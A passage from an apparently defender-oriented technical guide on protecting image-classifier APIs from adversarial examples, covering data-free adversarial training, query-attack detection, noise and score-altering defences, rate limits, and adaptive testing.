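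Kassis and colleagues recommend ten draws for small images and eight for ImageNet, with more draws when security matters more than speed. Each draw also needs its own API call, so ten draws cost about one cent per image and 128 cost about 13 cents. The 20-draw vote that limited DC-4's loss on TextVQA to 4.0 points would cost two cents per photograph and take about 28 seconds if the draws ran one after another.

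## Measuring what the missing training data costs

An API customer lacks both the target model's weights and its training data, so tests of defences added outside the model can't show which gap matters more. DataFreeShield, by Lee and colleagues, helps to separate the two effects. Its defender has the weights and can retrain the model, but has no real images. Comparing the result with ordinary adversarial training of the same network shows how much the missing data matters.

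### Training on someone else's images

Lee and colleagues first tested whether the defender could use a different dataset. They used MedMNIST, a collection of small medical image datasets that includes blood cells, kidney tissue, colon pathology, skin lesions and organ scans. They trained a ResNet-18 normally on one dataset, then adversarially on another or on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Because the datasets have different classes, they used the original model's output probabilities as labels.

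A few pairs of medical datasets, such as colon pathology and kidney tissue, gave some robustness, but most gave little. With CIFAR-10 as the substitute, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% on blood cells, compared with 70.36% for adversarial training on the original images. Accuracy was higher on OrganC, a set of organ scans, at 36.53% compared with 80.55%. Adversarial training makes a model stable around the images it trains on, and that stability evidently does not carry over well from CIFAR-10's vehicles and animals to blood cells.

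Unrelated images can still usefully supplement the original training data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) reports substantially higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adding cheaply collected images from outside the dataset. But the model also trained on the CIFAR-10 images.

### How DataFreeShield works

DataFreeShield starts from random noise and adjusts each image's pixels to reduce

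L = α₁ · L_class + α₂ · L_stats + α₃ · L_smooth.

L_class is the cross-entropy between the model's answer and a chosen class, so reducing it makes the model see that class in the image. L_smooth adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. L_stats uses information that many networks store in their batch-normalisation layers, namely the mean μ and spread σ of each internal feature across the training data:

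L_stats = Σ over layers l of ( ‖μ_l − μ_l(stored)‖² + ‖σ_l − σ_l(stored)‖² ).

The stored values are a faint record of the missing data, and matching them pushes the synthetic images towards similar features.

Earlier methods fixed the three weights α, which tends to produce tight clusters of similar images. DataFreeShield draws new weights between 0 and 1 for every batch of 200 images, so some batches resemble their chosen classes more closely and others match the stored statistics better. Lee and colleagues made 60,000 images this way for CIFAR-10. With WRN-28-10, a large classifier, that takes about 22 hours on one consumer graphics card.

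The next step is adversarial training. The defender keeps the original model T unchanged and trains a copy S, which starts with the same weights, to reduce

KL(S(x), T(x)) + KL(S(x′), T(x)) + KL(S(x′), S(x)),

where x is a synthetic image and x′ is a version of it attacked on S. The first term preserves T's answers on unaltered images, the second teaches S to give those answers under attack, and the third penalises any change in S's own answer. T's probabilities act as soft labels. If an image meant to show a dog looks 60% dog and 30% cat to T, the copy learns that mixture instead of a misleading "dog".

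A gradient filter called GradRefine then decides which weights to update. For each weight k, it compares the gradients g from B batches:

A_k = (1/B) · Σ over b of sign(g_k⁽ᵇ⁾).

If |A_k| is below 0.5, the weight stays as it is. Otherwise, the update uses only the gradients that have the majority sign. With ten batches, an eight-to-two split gives 0.6, so the weight is updated using the eight, while a seven-to-three split gives 0.4 and leaves the weight unchanged. This is meant to ignore quirks of particular synthetic batches that would not help on real images.

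### Results on CIFAR-10

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, DataFreeShield gave WRN-28-10 an accuracy of 86.74% on clean inputs and 43.73% under AutoAttack, with the attacker having access to the weights. Two adaptive attacks lowered the accuracy under attack by less than a tenth of a percentage point further, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, left it at 55.12%. The 43.73% is therefore unlikely to be an overestimate caused by unreliable gradients.

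Lee and colleagues compared this with four adapted methods, none of which exceeded 9.47%. The comparison is not very informative because the four methods were designed for model stealing, compression and copying robust models, and three of them performed at about chance level even on clean images.

A more useful baseline is DataFreeShield without its three additions. With fixed loss weights, the standard adversarial-training loss TRADES and no GradRefine, WRN-28-10 reached 37.96%. The additions raised that by about six points, but they raised the much smaller ResNet-20 by over 20, from 2.03% to 22.65%.

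The benefit of random weights seems to depend on soft labels. When Lee and colleagues combined random weights with TRADES, which relies on each image's assigned class, ResNet-56 reached 9.36%, compared with 24.34% with fixed weights. With soft labels, random weights helped or made little difference on all three networks. Random weights probably produce more images that don't match their assigned class, and soft labels make those images less harmful.

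The next table compares DataFreeShield with adversarial training on the real CIFAR-10 images. Both use WRN-28-10, and each row uses the same budget for training and testing:

| Budget | Real images: clean | Real images: AutoAttack | DataFreeShield: clean | DataFreeShield: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 86.34% | 74.81% | 91.56% | 68.12% |
| 4/255 | 82.89% | 62.84% | 86.74% | 43.73% |
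| 6/255 | 77.89% | 52.23% | 81.26% | 26.07% |
| 8/255 | 76.76% | 44.04% | 76.63% | 14.79% |

Without the training data, robust accuracy was about seven points lower at 2/255 and 29 lower at 8/255. Up to 6/255, DataFreeShield had higher clean accuracy, so part of the gap reflects a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. At 8/255, clean accuracy was the same with and without the data, and only robust accuracy differed. The gap was larger for smaller networks. At 4/255, it was 19 points for WRN-28-10 and 32 for ResNet-20.

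### Comparison with current adversarial training

These gaps probably understate how much accuracy is lost without the training data, because the real-data baseline is weak by current standards. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained the same architecture at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 20 million generated images. Their model reached 93.17% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 67.86% at 8/255 and 89.42% at 2/255. DataFreeShield reaches 14.79% and 68.12% at those budgets, so the gaps grow to 53 and 21 points.

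Huang and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 result at 4/255, so DataFreeShield's 43.73% can't be compared directly with their results. Comparing it with their 67.86% would favor DataFreeShield, because its attacker had half the perturbation budget.

The weak baseline is even more misleading on SVHN, where it makes real data seem hardly to matter. At 8/255, Lee and colleagues report 32.94% with real images and 31.77% without. But *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists an earlier result of 56.83% for the same architecture and budget with no generated images, and reports 64.01% after adding 50 million.

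The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The realistic ceiling for accuracy under attack is probably nearer 90% than 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks on a very robust model sometimes change an image so much that people no longer see the original object either.

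The diffusion models that generated the images in this work were trained on CIFAR-10's own training set, so the images are not data-free. Once a generator has been trained on the right data, the classifier hardly needs real images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one model entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7%. DataFreeShield's synthetic images contain only what a classifier retained from its training data, and its robust accuracy levelled off at about 50,000 to 60,000 images. Wang, Pang and colleagues, by contrast, still gained more than three points by going from one million generated images to 20 million and training for longer.

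### The medical comparison

Lee and colleagues also compared DataFreeShield with three defences that leave the weights unchanged. DiffPure used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. DAD used a detector trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted to the medical test images. TTE, a 2021 method, averages the model's answers over flipped and cropped copies of the image. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, all with ResNet-18:

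| Defence | Blood cells | Colon pathology | Organ scans (OrganC) | Kidney tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean only) | 95.5% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 67.6% |
| DAD | 92.0% / 0.0% | 91.3% / 0.2% | 80.2% / 12.6% | 55.9% / 4.4% |
| DiffPure | 49.0% / 8.7% | 19.7% / 8.9% | 69.7% / 19.0% | 26.2% / 9.1% |
| TTE | 9.1% / 8.9% | 76.6% / 0.4% | 61.0% / 16.0% | 56.6% / 0.0% |
| DataFreeShield | 59.9% / 19.3% | 33.1% / 25.4% | 83.4% / 42.6% | 32.1% / 31.6% |
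| Adversarial training on the original images | 86.7% / 70.4% | 74.4% / 49.4% | 91.1% / 80.6% | 50.3% / 34.3% |

On blood cells, DAD kept most of its clean accuracy but lost all of its robustness, which was 37.37% on CIFAR-10. DiffPure lost most of its robustness and nearly half its clean accuracy, presumably because its diffusion model was trained only on everyday photographs and alters the details that distinguish cell types. A diffusion model trained on medical images might do much better, but this test did not include one.

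DataFreeShield has the highest robust accuracy of the four in every column, but its results on specialised images are poor. If all errors are equally harmful and the undefended blood-cell model gets every attacked image wrong, as ordinary models usually do at this attack budget, DataFreeShield does less harm than no defence only when more than about 65% of inputs are adversarial. Training with the original data lowers that threshold to 11%.

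The result on kidney tissue is not really a success either. About 32% of those images belong to the largest class, so a model that always named that class would match DataFreeShield's accuracy almost exactly, with or without an attack. The same problem affects the skin-lesion dataset, where Lee and colleagues remark that DataFreeShield almost matches a model trained on real data (61.85% against 63.01%). About two thirds of the images in that dataset show ordinary moles, and both models have a clean accuracy of 67%.

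DiffPure beat DataFreeShield under AutoAttack in three of the 16 combinations of eight medical datasets and two networks. On the OrganA dataset of organ scans, using ResNet-50, DiffPure scored 42.79% and DataFreeShield scored 37.42%.

### Why robust models need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an ordinary one, whatever the training method or type of model.

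Suppose each picture consists of 10,000 numbers. In the average cat picture, every number is +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern, and in the average dog picture the signs are reversed. Each real picture is one of these averages with random noise added to every number, with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier trained on one cat picture uses that picture's numbers as weights. It multiplies each weight by the matching number in a new picture, adds the results, and labels the new picture "cat" if the total is positive.

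For new cats, the total averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,600, so the answer is almost always right. The noise in the weights mostly cancels out. But an attacker can change every number by 0.5 in the direction opposite to its weight's sign, so the effects add up instead of canceling. This lowers the total by about 20,000, and the classifier fails.

If the learner averages 25 examples, the noise in the weights shrinks from 5 to 1. The same attack now lowers the total by only about 5,800, and the model answers "cat" by a wide margin. Schmidt and colleagues showed that, in a model of this kind, a single example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) points out that the size of this gap depends on the data.

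The extra examples don't need human labels. In the example above, the learner who has seen one cat could label another 24 pictures almost perfectly and then average all 25. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained an ordinary classifier, used it to label new images, and then trained a robust classifier on all the images. Their CIFAR-10 model scores 59.53% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on RobustBench. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

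This matters to an API customer because the target model already labels images accurately. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes how a non-robust classifier can label data for training a robust one. With the vendor's permission, a firm that receives thousands of suitable pictures from its customers could label them with the API and train its own robust model. Most defenders lack suitable images, and neither theory nor DataFreeShield offers a good substitute.

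### What an API hides

DataFreeShield needs several things that an API withholds:

| DataFreeShield needs | API that returns scores | API that returns labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stored batch-normalisation statistics | Hidden | Hidden |
| Gradients for adjusting the synthetic images | Estimated through queries | Hidden; a surrogate can stand in |
| Soft labels | Available | Hidden |
| Weights to start from and replace | Hidden | Hidden |

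The stored statistics are the hardest to replace because a surrogate's own statistics describe the proxy or synthetic images it was trained on, not the missing data.

Estimating the gradients very roughly, with two queries per step, would take 240 million queries to make 60,000 images in 2,000 steps each. That would cost $240,000 at the price assumed earlier. Black-Box Ripper's search produces images that the API classifies with high confidence for far less. GradRefine needs nothing from the API, so a defender could use it when training a repair network, though Lee and colleagues did not try this.

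The effect of missing access is harder to measure than the effect of missing data. The difference between DataFreeShield's robust accuracy and DBMA's doesn't measure it, because DBMA was tested on a different target model, with a different budget and an attacker who didn't have the weights. But access clearly matters, because without it the defender can't make the target model itself more robust, however many images they have.

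### When to ask the owner instead

Before building an outside defence, a defender should find out what the model's owner can provide. The three useful requests are a robust version of the model, in-house adversarial training, and a small sample of data. In-house training suits private data because neither the images nor the weights have to leave the owner's premises.

1. If the owner already has a robust version, test it first. It needs no extra queries, and its robustness doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret.
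2. If the owner has no robust version but still has the data, ask for in-house training. This is most important for specialised images and for budgets above about 2/255, where DataFreeShield's results fall furthest behind.
3. If the owner has deleted the data but kept the weights, suggest that they run DataFreeShield. It is most promising for small budgets and everyday images.
4. If the owner won't retrain the model, ask for a few hundred labelled images, and for several thousand unlabelled ones if possible.
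5. Rely on an outside defence alone only if the owner refuses all of this, or as a stopgap while the owner retrains the model.

A robust model usually has lower clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found average gaps of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. DBMA lost a similar 8.8 points on CIFAR-10 but gave much less protection. The request should therefore state both a budget and a minimum clean accuracy.

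The owner also needs compute for the training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a typical adversarial training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Training their best model took more than 10²¹ operations, but an owner can do well with less. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 63.35% robust accuracy, about ten points below that model, using one million generated images and a much smaller network.

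A few hundred labelled images are not enough to train a robust model, but they let the defender measure the loss of clean accuracy instead of guessing it from synthetic images. With 500 images and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error is roughly 3.5 percentage points. Several thousand unlabelled images would also improve a surrogate or repair network.

### Shrinking a robust model without data

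The owner's robust model may be too large for a camera or a phone. *Out of Thin Air* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes DFARD, which trains a small model to imitate a robust one without real images. A generator makes images that the robust model can still classify but on which the two models disagree. The small model then learns to match the robust model's probabilities on attacked versions of those images.

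DFARD makes the task harder as the small model improves. It divides both models' logits by a temperature τ, which flattens the probabilities when it is large. With C classes,

τ = max(C × average confidence gap, 1),

where the confidence gap is the difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the robust model's preferred class. With ten classes, a gap of 0.6 gives a temperature of 6, and a gap below 0.1 gives 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

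A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 66.44% accuracy on clean images and 32.14% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The AutoAttack result is more than twice DataFreeShield's 14.79% with a much larger network, but the robustness came from the original model. When Lee and colleagues gave DFARD an ordinary model to imitate, it scored 0.02% at the easier budget of 4/255.

The published figures may also be slightly optimistic, because Wang, Chen and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy under attack. A defender with a small labelled sample could do the same. The sample should include every class, because *FERD* (2025) found that models distilled without data can be much less robust on some classes than on others. Its method generates extra images for the weak classes.

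DFARD needs gradients through the robust model, so the model's owner would have to run DFARD or share the weights. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) describes how to copy a robust model using only the labels it returns, which an API customer could do with the owner's permission.

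## Limiting attacks that work by repeated queries

A preprocessor changes the target model's input, but an attacker can still query the defended API and watch how its answers change. If the preprocessor always treats an image the same way, as DBMA's filter and repair network do, the attacker doesn't need to know how it works. Patterns that the preprocessor removes leave the score unchanged, so the attacker drops them and keeps the ones that get through. The defender therefore also needs measures that act on the sequence of queries or on the answers.

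### What the attacker sends

Square Attack tries to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It picks a random square in the image, shifts the values inside it up or down by the full budget, and queries the model with the result. It keeps the change only if the margin falls. The squares shrink as the attack goes on, and the attack succeeds once the margin is below zero. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) tested it on undefended classifiers with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. It succeeded on at least 98% of images, after an average of 137 queries on CIFAR-10 and 77 on ImageNet.

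HopSkipJumpAttack needs only labels. It starts from an image that already gets a wrong label and uses binary search along the line between that image and the original to find a point close to the decision boundary. It adds small random patterns uᵢ to this point and records φᵢ = 1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is right. The average of (φᵢ − φ̄)·uᵢ, where φ̄ is the mean of the φᵢ, points roughly towards the wrong class. The attack takes a step in that direction, halves the step until the label is wrong, and searches for the boundary again, getting closer to the original each time. With a wrong label chosen in advance, the median attack took 957 queries on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet (Li, Shan et al., 2020, *Blacklight*).

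Both attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which a defender can look for. A defender can also blur the fine distinctions the attacks depend on. Square Attack compares two similar scores, and HopSkipJump relies on the labels of images right next to the decision boundary.

### Detecting near-duplicate queries

Blacklight gives every incoming image a fingerprint and compares it with those of earlier queries:

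1. Round the pixel values in steps of 50, on the 0–255 scale.
2. Write the values in a row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 windows.
3. Turn each window into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. A secret value, the salt, goes into the calculation so that outsiders can't predict the result.
4. Sort the hashes numerically and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
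5. Reject the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one earlier query.

If two queries differ by 1 in every value, rounding gives a different result for about one value in 50, so about two thirds of the 20-value windows (0.98²⁰) still match. The fingerprints overlap enough for Blacklight to reject the second query. If the queries differ by 8 in every value, only about 3% of the windows match.

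Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries when the service rejected the queries Blacklight flagged. Very short attacks are harder to detect. When the team thinned the recorded attacks to ten queries each, detection ranged from 31% to 100%, depending on the attack.

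In these tests, the defence rejected fewer than 0.1% of harmless images. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of 0.2% on about a million small photographs. At that rate, a service receiving a million queries a day would wrongly reject 2,000 of them. The rate is probably higher in real traffic, because users resend a picture after a timeout, upload several shots of the same scene, or submit frames from a fixed camera.

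A provider's detector can also interfere with a customer's own defences, because it may mistake their repeated queries for an attack. Randomized smoothing sends 100 or more noisy copies of each image to the target model, and voting with a purifier sends about ten cleaned versions. A customer who runs such a detector should put it before these steps, so that it receives each user's image only once.

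### Attacks that adapt to the detector

Feng and colleagues noticed that an attacker can learn something about the detector from each rejection. Their method, OARS, uses binary search to find how little queries can differ while the detector still usually accepts them. It then runs an ordinary attack with changes of that size. If the detector rejects a query, OARS tries another random one.

In their standard form, none of the six attacks they tested ever got past Blacklight. Randomly rotating, shifting and zooming each query let Square Attack succeed on 33% of CIFAR-10 images but hardly helped the other five. With OARS, all six succeeded on 81% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives results for three of them, with the average number of queries per success:

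| Attack with OARS | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 93%, 218 queries | 84%, 173 queries |
| NES | 99%, 1,540 queries | 100%, 10,551 queries |
| HopSkipJump | 82%, 1,615 queries | 50%, 27,620 queries |

At normal API prices, Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost of most successful attacks and about $18 in the most expensive case. A stricter matching threshold raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight was combined with PIHA, another detector, Square Attack succeeded 95% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

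Recent detectors use more than the similarity between pairs of images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links related queries in a graph and analyzes the graph's structure with a neural network. It reports better results than Blacklight and PIHA on six attacks and their adaptive versions. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also tracks how the model's scores change over a series of queries, since an attack gradually pushes the scores in one direction. This lets the detector catch less similar queries, such as those OARS sends, with fewer false alarms. Its false-positive rate was 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector, but 6% is still high for a public service.

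### Adding random noise to inputs

Random Noise Defense (RND), by Qin and colleagues, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every incoming image. An attacker who tries a step of size μ in direction u then sees the difference

f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are two random patterns and ν is the strength of the noise. The larger ν is compared with μ, the more often the attacker misjudges a step.

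Suppose a useful square lowers the margin by 0.01, and the noise gives each reading a standard deviation of 0.02. The attacker then wrongly discards the square 36% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each image cuts this to 13% but takes ten times as many queries.

With ν = 0.02, or about 5 on the 0–255 scale, RND reduced clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. The attackers had up to 10,000 queries per image and could choose their step size and average the outputs they received. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, fell from 97% to 52%. Square Attack's fell only from 98% to 88%, probably because it makes much larger changes at each step, which stand out from the noise. If all errors are equally harmful, RND is worthwhile against Square Attack only when at least about a quarter of inputs are adversarial.

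Byun, Go and Kim (2021) tested eight attacks in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* and report that adding a little noise to each input neutralises most query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy.

A provider can do more than a customer because it can modify the model. Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model on noisy images so that it tolerated noise of 0.05. Square Attack's success rate fell to 62%, and clean accuracy was 92.4%. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) instead adds the noise to the features inside the model, and reports that this also helps against label-only attacks.

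Majority voting protects a purifier against resubmitted images, but it weakens defences that rely on randomness because it averages out the variation that makes an attacker's search difficult. A service that uses voting should at least return only the winning label, not the averaged scores.

### Returning misleading scores

Noise makes scores less reliable, but a defender can also make them point the wrong way. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, do this with a method they call AAA. It takes the margin l between the two highest logits, divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length 6, and reverses each interval. If c is the middle of the interval that contains l, the API returns scores with a margin of

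2c − l.

The API shows a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the displayed margin rise and discards a useful step. The top label stays the same because the displayed margin never falls below zero.

In the main test, Square Attack had 2,500 queries per image. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
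|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 9.3% |
| RND | 49.2% | 50.5% |
| Adversarial training | 67.4% | 51.1% |
| AAA | 80.6% | 62.5% |

RND looks better here than in its own paper, where attackers had a larger budget and four times as many queries.

AAA did not lower clean accuracy and took about 0.15 milliseconds per image. It also adjusts the top score to match how often the model is right, which on CIFAR-10 reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Scores for individual images can still be far off. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues found in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) that AAA moved an average of 14 percentage points of probability between classes on ImageNet. If a clinic used these scores to send its least certain scans to a specialist, it could send the wrong ones.

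An API customer can apply AAA to the scores it passes on to its own users. Probabilities are enough for this, as they are for DAD's detector. The confidence adjustment needs labelled images (Chen and colleagues used 1,000 for CIFAR-10), but a customer without any can skip this step.

### Attacks that change direction

An attacker who suspects that the scores are reversed can search in the opposite direction. To counter this, Chen and colleagues designed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the displayed margin rises and falls in a smooth wave. It performed well in their own adaptive tests, with 76.4% accuracy after 100 queries.

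*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) and *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) have since broken this defense with the same attack. It lowers the margin until it gets stuck, then raises the margin until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating, which carries it over the bumps in the wave.

Fu and colleagues' own defence, DLD, cuts each interval into 50 thin strips. In every other strip, the displayed margin falls as the true margin falls, and in the rest it rises. The attacker can't tell which kind of strip an image is in, so neither direction is reliable. The team tested it with several versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that WideResNet-50 classifies correctly. The budget was 0.05, with 2,500 queries per image:

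| Defence | Ordinary attack | Attack that reverses direction | Attack that sometimes accepts worse steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| RND, ν = 0.02 | 53.3% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| AAA, original version | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| AAA-sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| DLD | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues treat 60.9% accuracy as DLD's worst case. But the attack in the last column is weak, since it leaves even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy. A better-tuned version could probably reduce DLD's accuracy much further.

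Dashtbani and colleagues' defense, RLS, instead multiplies all the logits by a new random number for every query. This changes the scores but not their order.

The newest defence, GCD, comes from Javeri and colleagues in October 2026. It chooses the displayed scores ỹ so that following them leads the attacker as far as possible from the right direction:

minimise ∇m(x) · ∇m̃(x), with ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ 0.5,

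where y are the true scores, and m and m̃ are the true and displayed margins. This requires gradients from the target model, so only the provider can use GCD. It also distorts the scores about twice as much as AAA does.

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded within 1,000 queries on 99% of images with no defence, 47% with RLS, 43% with AAA and 31% with GCD. The team then tried averaging and direction changes on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier. The better of the two succeeded on 41% of images with AAA, 36% with RLS and 30% with GCD. However, the ordinary Square Attack did better against GCD on that model, succeeding on 34% of images, so GCD's lead over RLS is only about two points, within the margin of error for 1,000 images.

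### Why label-only attacks matter more now

All of these score-altering defences keep the top label, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use a label-only attack. Chen and colleagues accepted this limitation in 2022 because label-only attacks needed thousands of queries, while score-based attacks needed dozens.

Liu and colleagues' label-only attack on ResNet-50 succeeded on 97.5% of images within 1,000 queries. Javeri and colleagues tested defences on the same architecture, with the same perturbation budget and number of queries, and the best one held Square Attack, which relies on the model's scores, to a 47% success rate. An attacker facing that defence would do better to ignore the scores and use only the predicted labels.

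Altering the scores therefore protects a service little better than withholding them. It is useful mainly where users need some indication of confidence and the likely attackers run standard software. Duplicate detection and random noise at least apply to label-only attacks, which also send similar images and depend on consistent answers.

### Rate limits and multiple accounts

A limit of 100 queries a day per account would stretch the median HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10 to ten days, but an attacker with ten accounts could finish it in one day. The limit would not stop Liu and colleagues' attack on commercial services, which needed only about 10 to 20 queries.

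Detectors that treat each account separately have the same weakness. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced the idea of checking a user's query history, describes one such detector. Feng and colleagues beat it by moving to a new account after every ban. Square Attack needed two accounts on average, and HopSkipJump needed 21.

Blacklight compares each query with those from all accounts, so splitting an attack between accounts doesn't help the attacker. But two honest customers who submit the same well-known picture will also trigger it.

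Li and colleagues recommend rejecting suspicious queries instead of banning the account, because an honest user then loses only one request to a false alarm. But the OARS attack learns from these rejections. Returning a random label would hide the rejections, although Feng and colleagues point out that this could give the attacker a wrong answer for an unaltered image.

### Storing users' queries

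A detector has to remember past queries, which may be private. Blacklight stores only fingerprints of them, which take about 2 GB per million queries and are hard to turn back into pictures. However, anyone who has the salt can compute the fingerprint of a known picture and check whether a user submitted it. A hospital should therefore protect the salt and the fingerprints as it would other patient data.

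Deleting old fingerprints limits this risk but also removes the record of an attacker's earlier queries. Blacklight clears its records and changes the salt about once a day. An attacker who stopped at every rejection and waited for the next reset would need about three years to complete the fastest of the five attacks. OARS avoids the wait because most of its queries are accepted.

### What a customer can set

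A customer who offers a service built on a vendor's API can control what its own users send and receive:

| Measure | Customer, for its own users | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Returning only labels | Yes | Yes |
| Query limits and bans | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate detection | Yes, within its own traffic | Yes, across all customers |
| Noise added to inputs | Yes | Yes |
| AAA, DLD and RLS | Yes, if the API returns scores | Yes |
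| GCD, noise inside the model, fine-tuning | No | Yes |

Returning only labels is the easiest of these measures to implement, and it rules out Square Attack. Duplicate detection is a sensible addition where users rarely send similar pictures.

A customer's measures protect only its own service. If the vendor sells access to anyone, an attacker can open an account there, run the whole search on the target model, and send the customer's service only the finished image. Query limits and duplicate detection would not help, because the customer would receive a single, ordinary-looking request. The customer's preprocessor would be the only remaining defense, and it might work fairly well because the attacker's search did not include it. The customer should ask the vendor what limits and detection apply to direct users of the API.

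## Testing the defended API against attackers who adapt

Defences against adversarial examples often look much stronger in their first tests than they are. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven appeared robust because they disrupted the attacker's gradient calculations. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes similar retests of later defences. One team of defenders didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

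DBMA's published tests include no attack through its own filter and repair network, so anyone who deploys it has to run one. The same goes for most preprocessors. A sensible order is:

1. Fix the perturbation budget and list what the attacker knows.
2. Measure clean accuracy with and without the defence.
3. Steal several copies of the defended API and attack them.
4. Attack through a copy of the preprocessor, using BPDA and EOT.
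5. Attack through a public preprocessor of the same kind.
6. Run query attacks on the defended API.
7. Report the worst result for each image.

### Setting the budget and the attacker's knowledge

The defender should fix both before seeing any results, to avoid choosing the settings that make the defence look best. The budget should apply to the uploaded image, since that is what an attacker controls. If users upload photographs 1,024 pixels wide and the service shrinks them to 224, the test should perturb the large photographs and save them in a file format that the service accepts. Testing two or three budgets is worthwhile because a defence that partly works at 4/255 may fail completely at 8/255.

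| Attacker | What they can use | Attacks to run |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Answers from the defended API | Stolen copies and query attacks |
| Outsider who guesses the kind of defence | Public preprocessors as well | Attacks through a public preprocessor |
| Someone who has obtained the defence | The exact preprocessor | BPDA and EOT through a copy |
| Someone who also has the target model | All the weights | Direct gradient attacks, which only the model's owner can run |

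### Finding test images without the original data

Nayak and colleagues chose DBMA's filter setting using synthetic images but measured its accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets, which a defender without data would not have. The best substitute is a few hundred labelled images from the model's owner. Otherwise, the defender can hand-label images from the service's traffic or collect new images of the same classes, using synthetic images only if neither is possible.

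The only labels available for synthetic images are usually the target model's own predictions. A test with these labels measures how often an attack changes the prediction, and the target model's clean accuracy is 100% by definition. If the model correctly classifies 90% of the images before an attack, and the attack leaves 80% of all predictions unchanged, the share classified correctly both before and after the attack could be anywhere from 70% to 80%.

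Synthetic images can also make a defence look better than it is:

- Images from Black-Box Ripper tend to lie far from the boundaries between classes, so a small perturbation is less likely to change their labels.
- A repair network trained on one generator's images may work best on images from that generator. The test images should come from a different one.
- If the generator hardly ever produces deer, the test will miss a defence that fails on deer.
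- A purifier may erase details of real scans that the synthetic scans never contained.

Even 100 real, labelled images are enough for a rough check. The defender can run one quick attack on both sets and see whether the results differ by much more than chance would explain. The final test should exclude any images used to choose the filter or train the repair network.

### Clean accuracy and the undefended baseline

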